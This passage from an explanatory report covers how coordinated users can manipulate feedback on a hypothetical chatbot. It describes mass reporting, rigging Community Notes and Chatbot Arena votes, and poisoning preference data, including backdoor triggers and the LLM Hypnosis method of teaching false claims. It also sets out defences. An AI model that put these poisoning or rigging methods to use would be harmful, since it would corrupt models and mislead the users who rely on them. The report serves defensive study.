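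Platforms also weigh reports by who sends them. The Washington Post's *Facebook rating trustworthiness of users* (2018) revealed that Facebook was predicting users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one. Tessa Lyons, who managed Facebook's work on misinformation, said people often reported a story as false "simply because they disagree with the premise". Boing Boing quoted her as saying that if fact-checkers had confirmed someone's earlier report, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who reported indiscriminately. Facebook objected to the Post's headline and, in a statement published in MarTech's *Facebook to WaPo*, called the idea of a centralized reputation score "just plain wrong" and said it had built a process against indiscriminate flagging. The two accounts are compatible, since Lyons had also said there was no single score.

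A simple score for a reporter's reliability is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of the person's reports that staff have checked and *c* is the number staff confirmed. A newcomer starts at 0.5. Someone with one confirmed report out of one gets 0.67, and someone with 45 out of 50 gets 0.88, so a single lucky report does not outrank a long record. Campaigners can still earn high scores by reporting obvious spam for a month before they turn to their real target. Keeping a separate score for each subject makes this harder, but each score is then based on fewer reports.

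A score can also preserve reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers do not recognize a slur against a small group, they will reject reports of it, and the people who sent them will get lower scores. Staff may then check fewer of those people's later reports, so their scores have little chance of recovering. To prevent this, staff can send some reports from people with low scores to reviewers who know the subject and don't see the scores.

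European law allows a stronger response to persistent misuse. Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* reproduces Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to stop processing notices and complaints from people or organizations that frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn them first, limit the suspension to a reasonable period and assess each case individually.

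This rule suits someone who files hundreds of baseless notices, but not 4,000 forum members who each paste one complaint, because none of them has complained frequently. A notice can also be mistaken without being manifestly unfounded. The title of Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin's (2025) evaluation of reporting under the Act calls it unfair and unwise to expect users to know the law. Article 23 applies to notices of illegal content and appeals against a platform's decisions, so it does not govern thumbs-down ratings or complaints that a chatbot was merely rude.

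### Why the action rate is not an accuracy rate

Platforms can publish the share of user reports they acted on, but this can't be taken as the share that were true, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose Wren's platform receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 describe real violations. Reviewers act on 150 of those and, by mistake, on 50 of the 800 false ones. The action rate is 20%, the same as the true share, even though the reviewers made 100 errors by missing 50 violations and acting on 50 false reports.

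The share of reports that lead to action can be low even when the reports are accurate. Four hundred people may report one bad answer, and the platform may record a single action. It may also take no action, because the user deleted the post before anyone reviewed it or because the answer is harmful in a way the rules do not cover. The share can also be high because a campaign worked. If software removes any post that receives 50 reports, every false report in a successful attack counts as one that led to action. The flags on the *EastEnders* picture also led to action, which Facebook later reversed.

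To measure accuracy, staff need blind labelling of a random sample of reports, including those that reviewers originally rejected.

### Organized complaints can be true

Evidence that people coordinated their complaints explains why the complaints arrived together, but it doesn't show whether Wren said what they allege, or whether it was wrong. Victims find one another, supporters' groups circulate forms, and charities ask their members to write in. The families and football clubs hurt by Grok's posts in March 2026 would have had good reason to complain together. The EU even gives priority to notices from approved organizations, known as trusted flaggers. *There is literally zero funding* (2026) describes their work as short of resources.

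Developers should give the number of complaints less weight when the complaints are coordinated. Survey statisticians' formula for answers that are not independent gives a rough idea of how much less. If *n* people complain and *ρ* measures how closely their decisions are tied, from 0 for independent people to 1 for people who all follow one decision, the complaints carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.01, 4,000 complaints are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.1, either 4,000 or a million complaints are equivalent to about 10. Developers can seldom measure *ρ* well, so the formula is best used as a caution against being impressed by a large total.

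The formula doesn't measure whether a complaint is correct, and one complaint with a working link can prove that an answer exists. Staff should therefore group complaints by allegation and check each allegation once. Suppose 3,700 of the 4,000 complaints are that Wren wished drivers dead, and staff confirm this in the logs. Another 280 are that Wren misstates cycling law, but staff test Wren and find no such error. The last 20 are that Wren told a learner driver to ignore a temporary traffic light. That could be the most dangerous fault, and a developer who dismissed the whole wave as a campaign would miss it.

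Organizing a complaint gets it checked but does not guarantee a correction, which answers the objection that checking organized complaints rewards people for organizing. If the forum's allegation about cycling law is false, sending it 280 times still does not change Wren's answers. Ignoring organized complaints would also let campaigners discredit a true complaint by copying it thousands of times.

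Meta made a similar distinction in its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), which announced rule changes to help authentic groups and pages stay on its services when they had no part in a covert campaign that had targeted or co-opted them. The report also described Russian operations in Africa that used apparently unwitting local freelancers. Someone who repeats an organizer's message may sincerely believe it and not know who the organizer is.

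Wrongly dismissing complaints is likely to harm small minorities most, because their honest complaints can show nearly every sign of coordination. Suppose Wren wrongly tells people that a small religious community's funeral custom is illegal. Hardly anyone outside the community would notice the error. The community's association posts a link to the complaint form, with a template for members who are unsure of their English, and 240 of the 300 complaints come through that link. Many are from new accounts, and the members have reported the same posts before because they read the same posts. A detector would flag the wave as organized with high confidence, even though the complaints are correct.

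Mass reporting may also target small groups. In Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023), Michel Tran Duc of the activist group Viet Tan described a few volunteers facing several thousand paid trolls. The group relied on Facebook's human rights staff to reverse decisions that Meta's software had made after mass reports. A platform that only counts reports favours the trolls, but one that discounts all organized reports may ignore the volunteers when they complain together. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* found that reporting systems were failing people who faced online abuse and could traumatize them further.

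The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Checking the allegation about the funeral custom might take one employee an afternoon, while wrongly dismissing it would leave Wren repeating a false accusation in public, perhaps beneath posts by the people it concerns. So staff should normally check a new allegation before they decide how much its supporters' coordination matters.

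This policy has a limit, because campaigners with a language model can invent new allegations faster than staff can check them. Staff then have to start with the most serious ones and those that link to a real answer. They should also check a random sample of the complaints they would otherwise discard. If one in ten of those describes a real fault, the developer has been dismissing too many complaints.

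## Combining ratings so that one group cannot decide the result

Staff can settle a factual allegation by checking it, but users rate far more of Wren's answers than staff could check, and many ratings depend on judgement, such as whether a joke went too far. The developer has to combine these ratings into a score, usually without knowing whether some raters are working together. A well-chosen rule for combining them limits how much an organized group can change the score, even if nobody detects the group.

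### Limits, weights and medians

The simplest rule gives each account one vote per topic. Suppose 40 members of the motorists' forum each rate 50 of Wren's answers on right of way and call them all bad, while 500 other users rate two answers each and call a tenth of them bad. Of the 3,000 ratings, 2,100 are bad, or 70%. If the developer averages each account's ratings first and then averages the accounts, the figure falls to about 17%. This stops a few busy accounts from dominating, but it doesn't help when 4,000 members each vote once.

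A developer can also give more weight to ratings from people who have been right before, using a reliability score like the one for people who file reports. A rating from someone with a score of 0.9 would count three times as much as one from someone with 0.3. The scores should be based on ratings that staff have checked. If the developer instead counts a rating as right whenever it matches the majority, a group large enough to sway the majority will raise its own weights and lower everyone else's.

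Ratings on a numerical scale can be combined using other rules. Suppose 100 ordinary users score how harmful an answer is from 0 to 10. Twenty give it 1, sixty give it 2 and twenty give it 3. Thirty organized raters, now 23% of all raters, then give it 10. One possible rule, the trimmed mean, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest.

| Rule | Score before | Score after | Share of bad ratings the rule tolerates |
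|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3.8 | None |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | 2 | 3.4 | Up to 10% |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 25% at each end | 2 | 2.3 | Up to 25% |
| Median | 2 | 2 | Just under 50% |

A rule tolerates bad ratings if they can never push the score outside the range of the honest ones. The percentages are shares of the people who rated the answer, not of all Wren's users. A group made up of one user in a thousand can easily be most of the raters when few others rate an answer. With yes-or-no votes, the median is the side with more votes, so it gives no protection once the group is a majority.

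These rules also discard ratings from honest minorities. If only five people notice that an answer tells a learner driver to ignore a traffic light, and so rate it 10, the median will hardly change.

### Requiring agreement between groups

Bridging-based ranking scores an item by how much raters who usually disagree agree about it. Suppose Wren's raters fall into two groups that usually disagree. All 900 raters in group A call an answer harmful, but only 6 of the 60 in group B do.

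The raw share is 906 out of 960, or 94%. Averaging the two groups' shares, 100% and 10%, gives 55%. This removes the advantage of group A's size, but a unanimous group still contributes 50 percentage points, so almost any support from the other group takes the complaint past half. A rule that requires a majority in both groups rejects the complaint, and group A cannot change that by recruiting more supporters.

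Now suppose Wren's answer falsely claims that the religious community's funeral custom is illegal. The people in group A know the custom, and 54 of the 60 people in group B see nothing wrong because they have never heard of it. The votes are the same as before, so the rule rejects a true complaint. No formula that uses only these votes can distinguish the two cases.

A "don't know" option would help if people used it. If 50 of the 54 chose it, 6 of the remaining 10 people in group B would call the answer harmful, and the complaint would pass. But people often don't realize what they don't know. Requiring agreement therefore works better for questions such as whether a joke is cruel than for questions such as whether a custom is legal. When a factual complaint doesn't get agreement from both groups, staff should treat it as undecided and check it.

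### The Community Notes model

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can test the system.

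Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model at its centre. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For rater *u* and note *n*, the model predicts:

*rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ*

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *iᵤ* is the rater intercept, which is high for lenient raters and low for harsh ones.
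- *iₙ* is the note intercept, which serves as the note's score.
- *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the rater's and the note's factors, their positions on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The program starts with a table of who gave which rating to which note, and no information about anyone's politics. It then searches for the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor.

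The program penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so it explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. If only raters with positive factors like a note, the program can explain their ratings with a positive note factor and keep the note's intercept low. If raters on both sides of zero like the note, no single note factor can explain their ratings, so the program has to raise the intercept.

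*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) compares finding a note's values, once the raters' values are fixed, to drawing the best straight line through a set of points. Each rater's factor is on the horizontal axis and their rating is on the vertical axis. The slope is the note factor. The note intercept is the line's height at a factor of zero, after subtracting the overall mean and the raters' leniency.

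The same method can score the complaint about Wren, with "harmful" counting as 1. Suppose groups A and B are equally far from zero on opposite sides. The line passes through 1.0 at group A and 0.1 at group B, so its height at zero is 0.55, the average of those two values, even though A has fifteen times as many raters. If the overall mean is 0.17 and the raters are neither lenient nor harsh, the intercept is 0.38, which the penalties would lower slightly.

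Birdwatch rated a note helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40, so the complaint would fall just short. A note at −0.08 or below was rated "not helpful", and a note in between needed more ratings. According to Selvam and colleagues, 0.40 is still the usual threshold for showing a note.

Birdwatch also fitted the model twice. After the first round, it removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, then recalculated the scores without them.

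Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on users outside the pilot. In a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021, those who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. For notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", the reduction was 22%. In a later survey, which included some notes below the 0.40 threshold, the reduction for the model's notes was about 26%. This is good evidence that bridging selected more useful notes than counting votes did, although the researchers all worked at Twitter and were assessing its own product.

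However, most notes never reach the threshold. Of the 1.85 million notes in X's data in January 2025, 7.9% had helpful status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. If Wren's developer waited for this kind of agreement before acting, most complaints might remain undecided.

### How coordinated raters affect Community Notes

Organized groups try to influence the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes how the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. When a note refuted the claim, the channel asked its subscribers: "Please rate this community note as not helpful."

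In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues estimated how many such raters would be enough. They ran X's public code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm typically left at least 30% of the helpful notes unpublished.

They then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, only unhelpful notes appeared. The filter for unreliable raters failed because there were enough bad raters to shift the consensus it used to identify them. When bad raters targeted only notes from one side, about 20% could suppress every helpful note from that side and leave the others almost unaffected. If the honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from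 a particular side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

These figures depend on the simulated raters behaving like real ones. A fifth of the 1.15 million raters in X's data is about 230,000 accounts, which few campaigns could gather. But a much smaller group can affect a single note.

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, studied accounts that pretend to disagree. A rater's viewpoint factor is determined by their rating history, so one group can give its accounts different histories and then have them all support the same note. The model would count this as agreement across viewpoints when there was none. In a simulation, 100 accounts spread over most of the range of real raters' factors.

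The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would lift each recent note over the threshold, looking only at notes with at least 10 ratings and scores below the median. Fewer than 10 extra ratings would be enough for up to 10.7% of these notes if accounts could hold any position on the scale. With the positions that the simulated accounts actually reached, the figure was 7.0%. The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because one low point at the far end of a cluster can tilt the line so that it is higher at zero.

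Researchers estimate that moving one note costs about $30, nearly all of it for phone plans, since X requires each contributor to verify a phone number. This estimate is probably too low for a long campaign, because X has other safeguards, including detection of accounts that rate alike and a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side, and because a note that becomes visible attracts more honest ratings. In response to this research, X now also recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors for, and holds back the note if the two scores differ too much. If only 1% of accounts were eligible to rate a given note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

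Another weakness is that the model gives every rater equal influence over a note's score after adjusting for viewpoint. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) replace the note intercept with *ρᵤ × iₙ*, where *ρᵤ* is higher for raters whose ratings more closely track notes' estimated quality. They tested the change on 45 million real ratings, with added coordinated attacks on good notes by raters from the opposing side. The attacked notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the standard model.

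The improvement is useful but partial, and it depends on past agreement among raters. People who are right when most others are wrong would lose influence, and this might happen to the people who know the funeral custom. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally established what bridging-based ranking guarantees, so developers have to rely on tests like these.

### Training models on agreement

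A developer could also train a model to produce text that people with different views find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* for language models that write Community Notes, while people still do all the rating. A second model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The system would calculate the note intercept from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

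Combining ratings this way would make it harder for one side to train a chatbot such as Wren with thousands of thumbs-down ratings. But Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive and apparently neutral but wrong. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. Both risks seem serious for a chatbot that answers factual questions, because a vague answer about right of way might please motorists and cyclists more than a correct one.

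The proposal has no experimental results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on what it calls community feedback, but that signal came from citations of scientific papers. The paper therefore offers little evidence on whether bridging scores would work as a reward or resist manipulation.

### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Developers also use public votes to compare whole models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor sends a question to two models and votes for the better answer. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, which should stop people from favouring a particular company. It calculates scores from all the votes, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

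*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that hiding models' names from voters does not prevent them from favoring a chosen model. A simple program that counted the words in an answer could usually identify whether it came from that model, with accuracy above 95% on suitable questions. In simulations based on real votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of comparisons, an attacker would have had to ask about 45,000 questions in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

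*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third, and an attacker can use every comparison to promote a model. Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank. In a simulation with 129 models and 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it.

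They also tested three defences:

| Defence | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that repeat the same vote many times | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack | Attackers can vary their votes |
| Flag accounts whose votes differ statistically from normal ones | Detected some attacks well | When about a fifth of the attackers' votes were normal, detection fell to 20% and they lost under 15% of their gain |
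| Discard wins by models that past results gave less than a 30% chance | Reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven | Also discards honest votes for a model that is better than its record |

Both studies were simulations, and Chatbot Arena said it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its rankings. The site already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and tests to check that voters are human. These measures make each vote harder to cast, whatever formula the site uses to combine votes.

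### The limits of strategyproof feedback

A better formula might remove the reason to rate dishonestly. Suppose three people are asked how cautious Wren should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and they want 2, 3 and 10. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 5, but the person who wants 2 can pull it down to 4.3 by answering 0. If the median is used instead, the result is 3 and none of them can gain by exaggerating. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want.

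Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study this problem in preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They assume that several people have different preferences, and that each may give false feedback to bring the trained model closer to what they want. They show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that one person giving false feedback can be enough to make the model substantially misaligned. They prove only that such cases exist, so the result does not imply that one dishonest user would normally spoil a chatbot trained on millions of ratings.

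They also prove that any strategyproof method must perform *k* times worse than the best possible model. This has to be a worst-case limit, because if everyone wants the same thing, nobody has a reason to lie. For example, ten people might each prefer a different answer, with nine barely caring and one caring a great deal. The best choice is the answer the tenth person wants. If the method favoured people who claimed to care, all ten would claim to, so a strategyproof method has to ignore such claims. Choosing one of the ten answers at random would give the tenth person the answer they want only a tenth of the time.

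Developers can avoid some of this loss if they accept slightly weaker protection. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose combining medians with cautious estimates. Their method is approximately strategyproof, and the model it produces approaches the best possible one as the numbers of people and ratings grow. But the ratings must cover the relevant kinds of answers well enough. Baiting could weaken that coverage for a platform chatbot, because baiters influence which answers people see and rate.

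### Sock puppets and the cost of an identity

The proofs about *k* people also assume that each rater is a separate person. If one person runs most of the accounts, that person can set the median. Requiring a majority in both groups does not solve the problem either. In the example, 6 raters in group B called Wren's answer harmful and 54 did not. If 49 sock puppets with rating histories that placed them in group B also called it harmful, the count would become 55 to 54 and the complaint would pass. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account costs $3 a month, so the 49 accounts would cost $147 for a month.

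No formula that treats accounts alike can stop a group with enough accounts from deciding the result. If a certain number of real people could change the result, the same number of sock puppets with similar histories could too. A formula that no number of accounts could influence would have to ignore the ratings. The developer's remaining defence is to make each additional identity harder to obtain, for example by requiring a phone number, a payment or a minimum account age. These requirements exclude some honest people, and they do not stop thousands of real forum members from voting together.

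Inviting raters at random gives better protection for the same cost per account. Suppose a million accounts are eligible to rate Wren's answers and 5,000 of them are sock puppets. If anyone can rate any answer, all 5,000 can vote on the same one and overwhelm a few hundred ordinary users. If the developer invites 1,000 accounts at random, only about five will be sock puppets. Real people often ignore invitations, while the person running the sock puppets will answer every one. But even if only 5% of the real users respond, there will be about 50 honest raters, and the five sock puppets will cast roughly 9% of the votes, too few to shift the median much. To win a majority at that response rate, the attacker would need about 50,000 accounts, which would cost $150,000 a month.

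## Keeping manufactured feedback out of training

Inviting raters at random can protect a score, but developers also train models on unsolicited ratings. Training on those ratings changes the model's weights, which affects answers nobody rated, and staff cannot reverse the changes by recounting the ratings. Developers therefore have to decide before training starts which ratings a model may learn from.

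### How a rating changes the weights

When a user gives one of Wren's answers a thumbs-down, the platform stores the request, the answer and the rating. Weeks later, staff gather these records into a training set. A program works through the set in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one.

One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It gives each pair a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

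*L = −log σ(m)*, where *σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)*

The margin *m* measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training began. At the start, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model comes to favour the preferred answer and *m* rises to 2, the loss falls to 0.13. If *m* falls to −2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training has the strongest effect on pairs where the model's preference still differs from the rater's.

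The formula doesn't account for whether the rater was honest. If members of the motorists' forum mark an accurate answer about right of way as the worse one, the program makes that answer less likely.

### Attacks with an ordinary user's powers

Early poisoning experiments usually gave the attacker more power than a chatbot's users have. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two from 2023. Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned training examples to make a model treat chosen words as negative. Rando and Tramèr planted a hidden trigger in a chatbot by poisoning the preference data behind its reward model, which scores answers during training.

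Weeks and colleagues studied attacks on chatbots that learn from recent conversations, as many people believed Tay did. In these attacks, programs posed as normal users and held toxic conversations with the chatbot. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimus* that making 1% of the training data toxic is enough for such an attack. When they reproduced one of the attacks on a small chatbot, it gave toxic replies to 55% of toxic messages and 14% of harmless ones.

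People who rate a chatbot usually control only the request and the rating, while the model writes the answer. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough control to teach a model false claims. Their attacker words a request so that the model makes a false claim only some of the time, then gives the false answers a thumbs-up. The answers need to vary because praising something the model would have said anyway teaches it little.

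Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The main training method was KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and does not need paired answers. They then asked the trained model questions that did not use the attacker's wording.

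| What the attacker promoted | Test | Share of answers that followed the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | Choice of two statements | 5% before training, 51% to 65% after |
| Fake financial news | Choice of two statements | 34% before, 81% after |
| Insecure computer code | Choice of two programs | 53% after |
| Insecure computer code | Open-ended task | 60% after |
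| Invented facts or fake news | Open-ended question | Little effect unless a very large share of the data was poisoned |

The 65% came from a version of the attack that included the question people would ask later. The simpler version reached 51%, which is a large change from 5% but close to what guessing between two statements would give, so it may only have made the model's choices close to random.

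Adding clean data did not help much. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake story 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while most of the clean ones concern other things and so do not counteract that shift.

The results were more reassuring when the model answered open-ended questions in its own words. It mostly reverted to what it had learned before the attack, even with 40% of the data poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false content in only 16% of answers. Open-ended questions are also closer to ordinary use, because people rarely ask a platform chatbot to choose between two statements.

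When Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, the model chose the false claim in 11% of the two-way choices and repeated it in 5% of open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. The DPO result suggests that the weakness is not unique to KTO, but that its size depends heavily on the training method.

Insecure code was the exception in open-ended use. The model could already write the program either safely or unsafely, so the ratings only had to change which version it tended to write. If Wren behaves similarly, it would be easier for the forum to make Wren blame cyclists more often, which it can already do, than to teach it an invented traffic law.

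### What carries over to larger systems

A few hundred bad examples can corrupt a model even when its training set is huge. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

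They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In these tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The pattern also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

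Poisoning a chatbot's response to a trigger phrase is easier than poisoning its ordinary answers, because no clean document contains the phrase and contradicts the poisoned ones. The forum wants to change how Wren answers plain questions about right of way, and honest ratings of those answers would counteract the forum's. A small fixed number of bad ratings is therefore more likely to be enough on an obscure subject, which gets fewer honest ratings, than on a popular one.

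The first step of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* worked on GPT-5, which gave the attacker's answer in 43% of 150 attempts and so produced the variation the attack needs. But Hillel and colleagues could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards outsiders cannot test. Large developers such as OpenAI and Meta also combine ratings with other signals. Even the most diluted dataset in the paper was about 1% poisoned, whereas 100 bad ratings among ten million would be 0.001%.

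It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch languages, but they did not test whether triggers planted in the original training text survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. These experiments give developers good reason to check their ratings, but they don't show that a forum could change how a commercial chatbot answers in a week.

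### Recording, capping and excluding ratings

The first defence is to record where each rating came from. Staff can log the account, the time, the model version, the full thread and the link that brought the user there. This information has to stay with the rating when staff merge it into larger datasets. If they discover the forum's campaign two months later, they can find every rating that came through its link. These records intrude on users' privacy, but the developer can reduce the intrusion by replacing account names with codes and deleting the records after a set period.

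The developer can also cap how many ratings each account contributes on one subject. A single person could have supplied all 200 poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*. With a cap of two, the attacker would need 100 accounts, which would cost about $300 a month at the price researchers estimated for X. As with votes, a cap does little against thousands of real forum members.

Staff can also exclude baited threads, such as those where the user dictated the answer or planted text for the model to read. As when estimating prevalence, they should use the request and context to judge whether a thread is baited before looking at the answer or its rating. This would remove many of the contrived requests that the *LLM Hypnosis* attack relies on. But filtering out one wording would not be enough, since Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of wordings worked at least as well as a single one. Staff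 can keep the excluded threads to test how the model responds to baiting.

Excluding baited threads would not stop forum members from finding Wren's ordinary replies to strangers and marking down the accurate ones. Nothing in those threads looks contrived, so staff can catch these ratings only by examining the people who gave them.

### Scoring users and messages

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a small program to recognize unsafe messages, using labels from a mixture of "helpers" and "trolls". Helpers labelled messages correctly, while the standard trolls, who were half of the users, gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

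One method splits the labelled messages into several parts. It trains a checking model on all the parts but one, uses it to label the part left out, and repeats this until every message has a second label. The method marks a message as suspect if its two labels disagree, and a user as suspect if too many of their messages are.

| What the developer removes | Error rate of the final program |
|---|---|
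| Nothing | 31% |
| Suspect messages | 19% |
| Everything from suspect users | 23% |
| Everything from the worst users, and suspect messages from the rest | 12% |
| Exactly the bad labels, with perfect knowledge | 8% |

With helpers alone, the error rate was 4%. Combining the two kinds of score worked best because the trolls were often wrong but not always. The combined method also suits the forum, where a member might rate answers about parking honestly and lie only about cycling. But it also removed many good labels, and only 54% of the examples it flagged came from trolling.

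It also failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize and label them all safe. Training on everything gave an error rate of 21%. No method improved on this, and the combined method raised it to 28%. This may be partly because nobody had labelled similar messages correctly, so the checking model had nothing to compare them with. The same could happen with Wren if nearly all the ratings on right of way came from the forum, because the checking model would learn the forum's opinion and treat honest cyclists as trolls.

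These experiments were small, using 200 training messages at a time and invented trolls. Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 real messages to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Using a user's other messages again helped identify bad ones, but the program was classifying what people wrote to the chatbot rather than how they rated it.

Trust scores for raters have the same weakness as reliability scores for people who file reports. Goyal and colleagues warn that someone could rate honestly to gain influence and then use it on a few targets. The same precautions help, such as keeping a separate score for each subject.

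### Replacing bad examples

The Optimus defence replaces toxic replies in the training data instead of just removing them, so the model has an example of how it should have replied. A classifier first flags toxic conversations. The developer replaces each flagged reply with a harmless one, trains the chatbot on the repaired data, and then uses DPO to teach it to prefer the new reply to the toxic one.

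Cheruvu and colleagues tested this on a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, after making 30% of its training conversations offensive. The chatbot then gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic messages, compared with 9% when the added data was clean. Filtering out the conversations that the classifier caught lowered the rate only to 28%, because the ones it missed still made the chatbot more toxic. With the full method, the rate fell to about 1%.

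The method also works with some poor classifiers, because DPO can teach a general preference from a limited set of examples. But in a harder test with other kinds of toxicity, Cheruvu and colleagues made the classifier miss most replies that agreed with a toxic statement, the most common kind in that dataset. Between 28% and 46% of the chatbot's replies were still toxic, depending on how many the classifier missed.

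Optimus would help against people who try to teach a chatbot to be abusive, since a classifier can often recognize abuse from the text. It would help much less against the forum, whose preferred answers may be polite and fluent but wrong about who has right of way. The developer needs someone who knows the law to identify those errors.

### A trusted test set

Some bad ratings will get through every filter, so the developer should keep a test set that the public cannot influence. For Wren, staff could write 500 questions about right of way and have a traffic lawyer check the answers. They would test each new version on these questions and never use them for training. Most of the questions should be open-ended and neutrally worded, like those ordinary users ask.

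A general test would probably miss the damage. In one experiment, Hillel and colleagues put false claims directly into the training data, which an attacker could do only with access to it. The trained model chose the false claim 97% of the time, but its score on a test covering many school and university subjects fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. If 10 of 1,000 test questions concern right of way, getting all 10 wrong lowers the score by just one percentage point.

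The test set covers only the subjects that staff think to include. They can start with the subjects people ask about most and add any that suddenly attract unusual ratings. Some questions should also be about small groups, such as the religious community whose funeral custom Wren described as illegal.

### Training with and without a suspect batch

If staff suspect a particular batch of ratings, they can measure its effect on the model by training copies of the same starting model with the same method and settings, changing only the batch. Suppose they have 2,000 ratings that arrived through the forum's link, and they test three versions of Wren on 500 questions about right of way and 500 about parking.

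| Training data | Wrong answers on right of way | Wrong answers on parking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings only | 15 (3%) | 20 (4%) |
| Ordinary ratings plus the forum's 2,000 | 90 (18%) | 21 (4%) |
| Ordinary ratings plus 2,000 from other users on right of way | 14 (3%) | 19 (4%) |

The third version shows that the extra errors did not come simply from adding more ratings about right of way. Staff should train each version several times, because chance differences between runs can also change the answers. If the result holds, they can leave out the forum's ratings without proving who organized them.

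If the forum's ratings had instead reduced the errors from 15 to five, staff would have a good reason to keep those ratings, even though the members had acted together.

Training several copies of a large model is expensive, but saving money with a small model and a simpler training method can give misleading results, as the difference between KTO and DPO in *LLM Hypnosis* shows. A cheaper test is most useful if it keeps the developer's real training method and shortens the training.

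### Why correcting for noise fails here

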